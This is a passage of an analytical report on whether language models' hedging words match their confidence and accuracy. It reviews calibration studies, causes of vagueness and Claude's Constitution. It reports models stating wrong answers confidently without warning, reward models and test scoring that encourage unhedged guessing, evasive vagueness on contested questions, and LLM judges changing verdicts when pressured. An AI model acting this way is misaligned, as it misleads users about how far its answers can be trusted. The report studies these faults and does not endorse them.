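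**Collecting readers' probabilities.** The next step is to give the answer to a new group of readers, name one event, and ask how likely the answer makes that event sound. The event is the claim itself if the claim passed the previous check, and otherwise the event that the decision depends on, here a joist that needs replacing. In the second case, the spread in readers' probabilities will include disagreement about the claim as well as about the probability phrase, because a homeowner faces both kinds of uncertainty.

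**A developer can count how often readers' decisions would differ.** Suppose the chatbot's answer is now "Possibly the surveyor you hire this month will tell you to replace a joist". The claim passes the check, but five new readers put its probability at 5, 15, 30, 40 and 50%. At the homeowner's threshold of 10%, four of them would pay for the inspection and one wouldn't, so four of the ten possible pairs of readers would disagree. If users' thresholds are unknown, the developer can instead use the average gap between two readers' estimates, which is 23 percentage points here. Since the claim has already passed, the developer can leave it unchanged and revise only "possibly".

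## Do a model's hedges track how likely it is to be right?

Suppose the chatbot tells the homeowner that a surveyor who opens the wall this month will "almost certainly" find a joist that needs replacing. The claim is definite, and most readers take "almost certain" to mean about 95%, but the answer can still mislead. The chatbot might give a different answer if asked again, in which case the wording hides the model's uncertainty. Or it might give the same wrong answer every time.

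Each fault needs its own test. One test compares the wording with the model's intrinsic confidence, and the other compares the wording with how often the claims are true. The figures below are invented, and each row represents a large group of claims.

| Probability the wording conveys | Repeated answers that agree | Claims that are true | Does wording match confidence? | Does wording match accuracy? |
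|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 75% | 95% | 75% | No | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | 60% | No | No |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors like those in the second row "honest mistakes", which a developer can fix only by giving the model more knowledge. The problem in the last row should be easier to fix, because the model's repeated answers already show uncertainty that its wording leaves out.

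### Scoring the match with confidence

The usual score comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. An LLM judge estimates the decisiveness of each claim in an answer. The claim's intrinsic confidence is one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. Then

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

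Suppose the chatbot writes, "The joists are damaged, and the leak probably started at the elbow joint." The wording conveys 95% confidence in the first claim and 75% in the second. Out of 20 repeated answers, six contradict the first claim and four contradict the second, so the intrinsic confidences are 70% and 80%. The gaps are 25 and 5 points, which average 15, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

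This score doesn't reflect how much readers disagree about a phrase, because decisiveness is a single number, usually an estimate of what the average reader would say. For example, the five invented readers of "a real plausibility" gave a mean answer of 48%. If the model's intrinsic confidence were also 48%, the phrase would score a perfect 1, even though most of those readers would take away the wrong figure.

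Averaging faithfulness over many answers can overstate how well a model's wording tracks its confidence. For example, a chatbot might always sound completely certain while its intrinsic confidence is 95% on ninety questions and 35% on ten. Its average faithfulness would be 0.89, even though readers couldn't tell from its wording which ten answers it had low confidence in.

To prevent this, Yona, Aharoni and Geva use *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. They sort answers into equally wide bands of intrinsic confidence, average faithfulness within each band, and weight the bands equally. As *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) explains, this makes models comparable even if some are confident more often than others.

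The next table works out the score for three imaginary chatbots that never change their wording.

| Intrinsic confidence | Always sounds certain (100%) | Always says "likely" (75%) | Always says "about even" (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| cMFG | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

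The first chatbot shows why researchers treat 0.5 as the score of wording that carries no information, but this rule holds only for models that sound certain about everything. Yona and colleagues apply it to any model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. That is too general, because the other two chatbots' decisiveness is also independent of their confidence, and they score well above 0.5.

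Many models answer decisively even when they are unsure. Without special instructions, the models that Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested expressed no uncertainty and scored close to 0.5. The results in *MetaFaith* (2025) were similar, with scores near or below 0.5 and an average decisiveness close to 100%, even for answers about which the models were very unsure.

In 2026 Yona and colleagues reported that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on cMFG, which they interpret as weak alignment between wording and confidence. But a chatbot that wrote "likely" in every answer would score 0.69, so a score in this range isn't evidence of any alignment. In *MetaFaith*, telling models to express uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2, but a model could gain that much just by sounding less certain about everything.

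The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative here, and it was weak in both sets of experiments. When told to express uncertainty, models often hedged answers they were sure of and stated doubtful ones flatly. A researcher could also shuffle a model's phrases among its answers and recalculate cMFG. Only the amount by which the real score beats the shuffled one would show that the model had matched its wording to its confidence. (Whether training can produce a better match is a matter for the discussion of remedies.)

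### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which might make them better at detecting their own uncertainty. In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, using seven models and five sets of difficult questions on subjects including mathematics, science and law.

Comparing repeated answers is harder with such models, because each attempt can take a different route. The researchers therefore gave the model its own earlier steps, had it continue ten times from the same point, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original next step. A second estimate of confidence used the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, and a third combined word probabilities with the model's internal states and its confidence in earlier steps.

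| Model | Score using internal states | Score using word probabilities | Score using repeated continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

These scores are higher than 0.5 to 0.7, but they come from a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. Over a narrow range, a model can score very well without varying its wording. For example, if its confidence ran evenly from 60% to 90%, writing "likely" every time would score more than 0.9.

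To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on worked solutions. The training didn't make the wording more faithful. Prompts that help ordinary models mostly failed to help reasoning models.

The three estimates of confidence also disagreed about the same text. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 82%, 61% or 70%, depending on the method. Its wording conveyed 55%, less than all three estimates, but it got only 11% of the questions right. The confidence and wording figures describe individual steps, while accuracy describes final answers, and one bad step can make the answer wrong even after many good ones. A developer who looked only at faithfulness might conclude that this model should hedge less.

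Yona and colleagues are more optimistic, citing two 2025 studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did. The disagreement may be partly about what to score, because Gani and colleagues judged the wording of the reasoning, while a homeowner would usually read only the final answer.

### Letting each model use words in its own way

All these scores assume that a phrase means what people take it to mean. A model could use "perhaps" only when it is 90% confident. People would misread it, but the word would still be informative to anyone who knew how that model used it.

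In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this using a phrase's *marker internal confidence*, which is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase. If a chatbot writes "probably" in four sentences, and its confidence in them is 90%, 85%, 80% and 65%, the marker internal confidence of "probably" is 80%.

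The researchers calculated this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. They kept phrases that a model used at least ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. They summarized the results with seven metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Range across models |
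|---|---|---|
| ID-MAE | Error when a phrase's average predicts the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| CD-MAE | The same error on a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| M-AvgCV | How much one phrase's average changes between datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| D-AvgCV | How much the averages of different phrases vary within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| MRC | Whether phrases keep the same order across datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
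| MAC | Whether a phrase's average rises on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| MCC | Whether it rises on datasets where cMFG is higher | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The first two metrics are gaps in probability, so 0.11 means 11 percentage points. The next two are standard deviations divided by the mean, and the last three are correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

For GPT-5, the error was 11 points within a dataset and 26 points between datasets. Someone who knows what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore badly misjudge what it means on another. The phrases were also close together. GPT-5's D-AvgCV was 0.16, so if its phrases averaged 80%, they would typically lie about 13 points from that average. The models' intrinsic confidence generally covered the whole scale from 0 to 100%, so a lack of doubtful answers doesn't explain the narrow spread.

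A model can easily be consistent if its phrases all mean nearly the same thing, so small errors alone are weak evidence of a stable vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, at 8 and 12 points, but its phrases also differed from each other as little as any model's, and it was the worst at keeping them in order. The error figures therefore mean little unless the D-AvgCV is reported with them.

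Most models seemed to order their phrases fairly well, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But for most of the models whose results Liu and Cohan list, whether a sentence has a hedge at all is a better indicator of confidence than which hedge it has. When they removed the sentences without a hedge, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.86 to 0.39, though the correlation for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, didn't change.

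The averages of the larger models tended to form several clusters, which suggests a few coarse levels of confidence rather than a single "unsure". A developer with enough test questions might be able to recover those levels, but the homeowner can't do so from one answer about one leak.

### Does the same phrase come with the same accuracy?

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answers were right when it used each phrase expressing confidence. On one dataset, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers, of which 20 (about 65%) were right. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

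Across seven models and seven datasets, a phrase's past accuracy predicted its accuracy on new questions from the same dataset with an average calibration error of about 8 points. On other datasets, the error was about 18 points. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number instead gave an error of about 17 points. Converting phrases to numbers can therefore work well for software that handles one familiar kind of question, but it loses its advantage over asking for a number when the subject changes.

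The ranking of phrases by accuracy also varied between datasets, with an average correlation of only 0.21. The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase mostly followed the model's general accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. On hard subjects, the models tended to keep using the same phrases and be wrong more often. If "probably" stood for a fixed chance of being right, a model would use it less on those subjects and switch to a weaker phrase.

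Among the seven models, the more accurate ones varied less between datasets in this respect (a correlation of −0.88), though seven models are too few to be sure of a trend.

### How often wrong answers come with a warning

Both of those experiments told the models to express uncertainty. A homeowner rarely asks for that, so it matters what models write when nobody has mentioned confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked only for accurate and concise answers.

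Each question came in two versions. One was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" A good reply to the second version asks which chief, and the researchers excluded such replies when they calculated error rates.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was a warning sign, but its absence offered little reassurance. Hedges were also rare. These figures imply that only about one answer in six had one, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had none.

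*AUROC* measures how well a model's hedges separate its wrong answers from its right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than every right one.

The models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, there is about a 22% chance that only the wrong one is hedged and about an 8% chance that only the right one is. The remaining 70% are ties. If we assume the hedged answer is the wrong one and guess when there is a tie, the chance of being correct is 0.22 + 0.70/2, or 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing every time. Sadi and colleagues used three levels of wording instead of two and got 0.56.

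The incomplete questions were a harder test, because a model that answers one has to guess what it is about. For example, a homeowner who asks "Is it safe to leave this?" without saying which pipe they mean might get a confident answer about the wrong one. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

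The 75.3% figure needs careful interpretation because Sadi and colleagues define "hedged" more narrowly than this report does. They counted wording such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. Some of the "unhedged" wrong answers may therefore have contained a probability phrase. The instruction to be concise could also have reduced hedging.

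The two raters who judged the wording agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.50. They reread the definitions, scored the wording again, and then agreed on every answer they had both judged. They evidently learned to apply the same rule, but other people might judge the same wording differently. The share of wrong answers that had no hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

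Models seem to have information about their errors that their unprompted wording leaves out, so perfectly faithful wording could track correctness better. Yona and colleagues reviewed signals that researchers calculate from the model itself, such as the agreement between repeated answers. On realistic factual questions, these signals mostly separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. The comparison with unprompted wording is rough because the models and questions differ.

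Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong on a quarter of questions. The model would have had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors to 5% by refusing questions it was unsure about. The researchers conclude that such a model should answer and express its uncertainty. This is a good argument for hedging over refusal, but faithful hedges can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the model's underlying confidence does, so a reader would still need another way to check the answer.

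### Does "likely" mean "wrong"?

If models use phrases differently from people, software could learn a separate number for each phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a method called VOCAL to do this. It gives each phrase a number *c* between 0 and 1 and averages the numbers when an answer contains several phrases. It then adjusts them to make the total penalty as small as possible, where the penalty for one answer is

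−log *c* if the answer is right, and −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong

For a phrase that always appears alone, the best value of *c* is the share of answers containing it that are correct. VOCAL also pulls the values for similarly spelled phrases toward each other to make the estimates for rare phrases more stable.

The researchers compared the results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with averages from surveys of people.

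| Phrase | VOCAL's number for GPT-4o | Average for people |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

There are several reasons to doubt Duan and colleagues' interpretation of this as evidence that GPT-4o and people mean fundamentally different things by these words. If they are right, the homeowner should take "likely" from GPT-4o to mean "certainly not".

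The values don't match what the phrases mean. "Because", "can" and "typically" have the same value as "very likely", 0.355, although "because" expresses no uncertainty. For the older GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical exam questions, "likely" scored 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. "Not completely confident" scored 0.003 on the medical questions and 0.760 on SciQ. The values probably reflect which questions each phrase happened to appear in. Medical exams, for example, often ask for the "most likely" cause, and a model may just repeat the phrase from the question.

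A phrase could easily get a learned value of zero by chance. VOCAL learned from 300 questions per dataset, and the list for GPT-4o has 23 phrases. If each answer contained one phrase and all phrases were equally common, each would appear about 13 times. Rare phrases would appear much less often. Suppose a phrase appears in only three answers, and answers with that phrase are right 65% of the time. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.35³, or about 4%, so we would expect about one of 23 such phrases to score zero. The researchers acknowledge that sparse data makes the values for rare phrases unstable. They chart how often each model used its phrases, but they don't list a count beside each learned value.

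Increasing the number of training questions from 100 to 500 raised VOCAL's AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60, which suggests that the values learned from 300 questions had not yet stabilized. The published values for GPT-4o are also all multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, and 0.677 is 21/31), and the paper doesn't explain why. Separately learned probabilities would be unlikely to follow this pattern, so the values may have been converted in some further step.

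Another problem is that the prompt listed uncertainty phrases, told the models to work them into the answer, and asked for a tone suited to "explaining to a friend". Even a model with high confidence in its answer had to pick something from the list, so its choice may be a matter of style. The result may therefore not apply to chatbots that hedge without being told to.

Other experiments with GPT-4o support the same conclusion. In the roundtrip test by Petridis and colleagues, the model's average error was only 7 points, so it can use these words as a consistent scale. Liu, Zong and colleagues looked for phrases with extreme accuracy values, counting only those used at least ten times. They found a phrase with an accuracy below 10% in just four of their 49 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so even a solid result about its vocabulary might not hold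 for its successors.

VOCAL is more convincing as a way to predict errors. On SciQ, its numbers predicted errors from GPT-4o's wording with an AUROC of 0.70. On grade-school mathematics, the averages from people did worse than chance for GPT-4o, at 0.41, while VOCAL reached about 0.6. So the phrases carry some information about errors, at least when the prompt requires them and the new questions resemble those used to learn the numbers. Numbers learned from one model's answers also worked on other models, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72 on SciQ, which suggests that different models use the phrases in somewhat similar ways.

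To find out whether a model uses "likely" differently, a researcher would need many more answers per phrase. Even with 100 uses of a phrase, the share of correct answers is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The model would also have to choose its own phrases, and the researcher would have to check that answers using each phrase were right roughly as often on a second subject.

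## Why do models give vague answers?

Researchers who test models on factual questions usually complain that the models hedge too little, while people who ask for advice or an opinion often complain that they get noncommittal answers. Both complaints can be right, because models word their answers differently for different kinds of question.

In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them for details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to give one.

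Figures for contested questions are harder to find. Some come from *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by a high school student working with a mentor. In February 2026, the student asked three small commercial models 50 factual and 50 contested questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

A third pattern is that models sometimes explain medical risks without giving numbers. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker tested how models explain words such as "rare", "common" and "likely" to patients in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*, the study used 800 prompts and four commercial models, and in some instances the models left out numbers more than 90% of the time.

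| Type of question | Models and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a news article | ChatGPT, March 2025 | 7.5% of answers hedged |
| General and specialist facts (Sadi and colleagues) | Five open-weight models, May 2026 | About 17% of answers hedged |
| Easy facts, asked plainly | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, February 2026 | Average hedging score of 0.07 out of 4 |
| Contested questions, asked plainly | The same three models | Average hedging score of 1.59 out of 4 |
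| What a medical risk word means | Four commercial models, published December 2025 | No number in over 90% of answers, in some instances |

The two middle rows are the most useful comparison because the models and the scale are the same. But we can judge a rate of hedging only by comparing it with how much doubt the question deserves. A low score is right for "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", but an answer to "Is remote work better than office work?" should include some hedging because it depends on the job. ChatGPT's 7.5% rate is too low because two-thirds of its answers were wrong.

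Counting hedges isn't enough to detect vagueness, as the medical answers show. If a patient asks what "rare" means and gets three friendly paragraphs without a number, the answer is vague even if it contains no "perhaps". A model can therefore hedge too little and be too vague in the same conversation.

### Five proposed causes

Some of the explanations that researchers have offered would make models hedge less, and others would make them vaguer.

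| Proposed cause | Expected effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | Hedges wherever people tend to hedge | Correlations, and an experiment with social roles |
| Preferences of raters and reward models | Fewer hedges on facts, perhaps more on contested questions | Measurements for facts, conjecture for contested questions |
| Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" | Guesses without a warning | A mathematical argument |
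| Caution on sensitive topics | Fewer numbers | Experiments that varied the prompt but not the training |
| Vague statements are hard to mark wrong | Fewer definite claims | Conjecture |

### Imitation of human writing

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it may copy their habits of hedging, which only partly reflect doubt. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status or about serious consequences. Hedging also protects a speaker's credibility if a claim turns out to be false.

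To look for signs of copying, Ulmer and colleagues counted phrases that express certainty or doubt in several collections of text, including news, books and Reddit comments. The mix of phrases varied with the kind of text. They then compared how common each phrase was in the collections and in models' answers. The rank correlation, measured by *Kendall's τ*, which runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 67 to 77% of pairs of phrases, the one that was more common in the text was also more common in the answers.

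This is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had trained on those collections, and a word such as "probably" could be common in both places just because it is useful.

Developers next train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Ulmer and colleagues checked four public datasets of such examples. In three, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although in most of the datasets the largest group was neutral or ambiguous. Training on these examples would more likely make a model sound certain than vague.

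Another experiment tested how social setting affects the way models express uncertainty. Six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. When given no role, most models expressed their confidence in only one form (words or numbers) or not at all. As citizens, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms.

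The questions were no harder, so the roles must have changed the wording without changing what the models knew. How well the wording matched the correctness of the answers also varied widely between roles. This is good evidence that models hedge for social reasons as well as from doubt. A researcher could find out whether they learned to do so from human prose by training copies of one model on text with different amounts of hedging.

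### What raters and reward models prefer

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer raters will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like a certain tone, the chatbot will tend to adopt it.

Reward models seem to score factual statements highest when they are worded plainly. Ulmer and colleagues summarize work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that reward models scored plain statements above ones with "I'm certain" added, and gave negative scores to statements with a weakening phrase. Leng and colleagues found a preference for high certainty in both a reward model and a chatbot trained on people's preferences. These direct measurements help explain why ChatGPT hedged so few of its wrong answers.

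If raters prefer firm answers, it is harder to explain why models answer contested questions vaguely. The student's post suggests that raters prefer cautious answers covering several viewpoints when a question is divisive, so models learn to hedge on those questions. Both preferences could exist, since a rater may want a firm answer about the date of an article and a balanced one about the ethics of eating meat. However, the student didn't test any raters or reward models. A direct test would give a reward model firm and balanced answers to the same contested questions and compare the scores.

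Some graders reward hedging. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for an LLM judge to award up to four points for phrases such as "it depends" and "in some cases", on the grounds that they make the other person less eager to argue. The judge gives little or no credit for filler that doesn't limit the speaker's certainty. This rubric is reasonable for measuring how pleasant a disagreement is, but a developer who used it to train a model would reward "it depends" even when the answer didn't explain what it depends on.

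### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring encourages false answers, because a model gets the best score by always guessing.

The arithmetic is simple. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing pays even when *p* is 1%. Suppose the test instead deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

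*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a deduction of one point, guessing pays above 50%. With three points, it pays above 75%.

Sadi and colleagues point out that if this account is right, models should usually guess when a question doesn't specify its subject, without saying that they are guessing. That is roughly what they found. But they varied the questions, and testing the cause would require training models under different scoring methods.

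The argument also explains vague answers less well than false ones. A grader who only checks whether the answer is correct gives "Lisbon" and "possibly Lisbon" the same score, so hedging makes no difference. A vaguer answer, such as "a city in southern Europe", usually scores zero. Short-answer tests should therefore lead models to make specific guesses, which is the opposite of what the homeowner with the leak experienced.

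### Caution on sensitive topics

Jackson and colleagues first found that models explain probabilities less often when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious, and later papers repeat this finding. Becker's Hospital Review reports that models avoided numbers more often in both cases, and that their answers became longer and easier to read. An anxious patient may therefore get more reassurance and less information about the risk.

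However, avoiding a number may sometimes be the better choice. The European Commission defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects up to 1 person in 1,000. In Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026), the models that gave a number put "rare" at up to 4% on average, which is 40 times that limit. A patient might be better off with no figure than with that one, and best off with the official definition.

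A test of nine models by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues seems to conflict with this result. They asked the models to describe forecasts about six subjects, from cancer and floods to restaurants and sightings of the northern lights, and found that how much was at stake had no consistent effect. In their discussion, they suggest that models may have learned to be more careful about medicine and floods, but their own comparison doesn't support this.

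The difference may arise because Cerda-Mardini and colleagues made models choose one phrase from a list, so a model couldn't avoid the question, while models in the medical study could write whatever they liked. Caution may have more effect on whether a model states a probability at all than on which phrase it picks when it has to choose. Most of the nine models were also small, so the two experiments aren't a close match.

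Neither experiment shows where the caution comes from. Developers could have deliberately trained the models to be cautious, raters could have preferred cautious answers, or the models could have learned caution from doctors' writing and health leaflets.

### A vague statement is hard to mark wrong

Nobody can prove an answer wrong if it says only that something is "a real plausibility." If graders penalize clear errors but overlook empty sentences, training will probably favor empty sentences. Accuracy scores that drop uncheckable claims also overlook empty sentences, as the invented copper pipe example showed.

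Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" appear in their results because models tend to use noncommittal language rather than precise statements that could be clearly wrong. They cite earlier work for this idea but didn't test it.

This is a plausible explanation of the leak sentence because it accounts for a missing claim and not just a missing number, but it is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same questions. The first copy's grader would ignore uncheckable statements, and the second's would count them as failures. If the explanation is right, the first copy should end up making fewer definite claims.

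### What happens when the user demands a straight answer

The student asked three models 100 questions of two types. Each model answered every question once with each of three prompts, which gave 900 answers. One prompt was the plain question, another invited the model to share "any caveats or nuances", and the third added, "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

| Type of question | Caveats invited | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
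|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Contested | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The student reports two kinds of effect size. *Partial eta squared* is the share of the variation in scores that one factor accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. It was 0.45 for the way of asking, 0.47 for the type of question and only 0.04 for the model. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. For contested questions, it was 2.67 between the invitation and the demand, which is very large.

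That comparison exaggerates what a user gains by being blunt, because its baseline is a prompt that asks for caveats. Compared with the plain question, the demand still had a big effect, lowering the score from 1.59 to 0.43, or by about 1.6 standard deviations.

The wording "no maybes, no qualifiers" explicitly tells models not to hedge, although the post says its prompts avoid such instructions and describes the experiment as a test of how commanding a prompt is. The results therefore mainly show that models obey when told not to hedge, and leave open whether an urgent tone alone would have any effect.

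The student also attributes Claude's higher average score to Anthropic's emphasis on caution. But the three models scored about the same on plain questions, with 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's score was clearly higher only when the prompt invited caveats (1.99, against 1.26 and 1.53), so Claude may simply have responded more fully to that invitation.

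Another limit is that GPT-4o-mini scored its own answers along with the others. A person who rescored 100 answers gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini 67% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. The student also tested only small models and didn't measure whether contested or factual answers were right.

The experiment does show that these models can write a firm answer to a contested question, so inability doesn't explain their vagueness. The firm answers aren't necessarily better, though. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to say without qualifiers whether eating meat is ethical, it wrote that it isn't, then added that removing the qualifiers had been misleading. This was the only one of the 900 answers in which a model criticized its own response in this way.

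The homeowner is likely to have the same problem. A chatbot told to "just tell me" may replace "there is a real plausibility that the leak has affected the structure" with "yes, it has". The new answer gives no more information about the joists, and it leaves out the doubt that the old one vaguely expressed.

### How "Jagged Judges" scores hedging

A hedging score depends heavily on what the judge counts as hedging. *Jagged Judges*, an August 2026 study from Meta, includes one of the more detailed rubrics. Under this rubric, an answer hedges if it includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. An LLM judge either answers yes or no, or gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a direct argument with no qualifications, 3 means several caveats around a position that is still clear, and 5 means the reader can hardly make out a position.

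This definition covers much more than weakened commitment. "Critics say rent control reduces building, but the evidence shows they are wrong" is a firm statement, but the rubric counts it as hedging because it mentions an opposing argument. Some of the study's prompts asked models to evaluate the evidence for and against a political position, so a model had to include what the rubric calls hedging to do what the user asked. Only a score of 5 comes close to describing an uninterpretable answer, and even that score is about the position taken, not how probable the answer makes it sound.

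The study tested how stable judges are, so it doesn't report how often the nine models it tested hedged. Yes-or-no verdicts on hedging changed about 0.1% of the time when the researchers repeated the same request, but 54% changed when they challenged the judges and kept claiming that three reviewers disagreed.

Under that pressure, about 90% of the changed yes-or-no verdicts moved to "hedged", while about two-thirds of the changed five-point ratings moved toward less hedging. Developers who only want to count hedges have no reason to argue with their judge, so the 0.1% is the relevant figure for them. It shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right, because the data had no correct labels for hedging.

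### What Anthropic asks of its models

*Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, states that Claude should acknowledge relevant uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The document also criticizes help that hedges everything. It calls "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" "epistemic cowardice" and counts it as a violation of honesty.

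Claude may still keep an opinion to itself. The document asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be careful about promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that it could influence public debate. Suppose a user asks whether governments should regulate social media. Claude could set out the main arguments and say openly that it won't take a side. Answering "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" could break the rule if Claude said it to avoid controversy. Both answers might score high on the "Jagged Judges" rubric, although only the second is evasive.

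There is little evidence on whether Claude models follow these rules. Anthropic warns that their behavior may not always match the document and promises to be open about the differences. In the student's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 hedged plain questions about as much as its two competitors did, but the score doesn't separate justified doubt from evasion. As noted earlier, models often only hint at an error that they can reject outright when asked directly. That is closer to what the rule forbids, but the finding covers several companies' models, and the cause could be politeness to the user rather than fear of controversy.

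The word "deliberately" makes compliance hard to check, because an answer's wording doesn't reveal why the model produced it. A tester could instead look for answers that a model has but leaves out. They might ask a question twenty times without mentioning confidence, then twenty times with a request for a definite claim and a probability. If the second set consistently made the same claim with a probability of around 80%, while the first only mentioned "many perspectives", the model could have given a more definite answer in the first set.

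## What does vagueness cost someone who has to act on the answer?

The homeowner must decide whether to pay for an inspection, and the chatbot's wording costs money only if it leads to the worse choice. We can estimate the cost of a vague phrase by working out which choice is better at each probability of rot, then counting how many readers of the phrase would choose the other one.

Let *p* be the probability of rot, *C* the price of an inspection, and *L* the loss that an inspection prevents if there is rot. A homeowner who skips the inspection loses *pL* on average, and one who pays for it loses *C* whatever the surveyor finds. Paying is therefore better when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

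*p* > *C*/*L*

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the inspection now costs $800 and finding rot early saves $2,000, the threshold is 800/2,000, or 40%.

The formula assumes the surveyor never misses rot. If the surveyor finds it only 80% of the time, an inspection saves $1,600 on average when there is rot, and the threshold rises to 50%. The formula also treats every dollar as equally important. Someone who couldn't raise $2,000 in an emergency might sensibly pay for an inspection at a lower probability.

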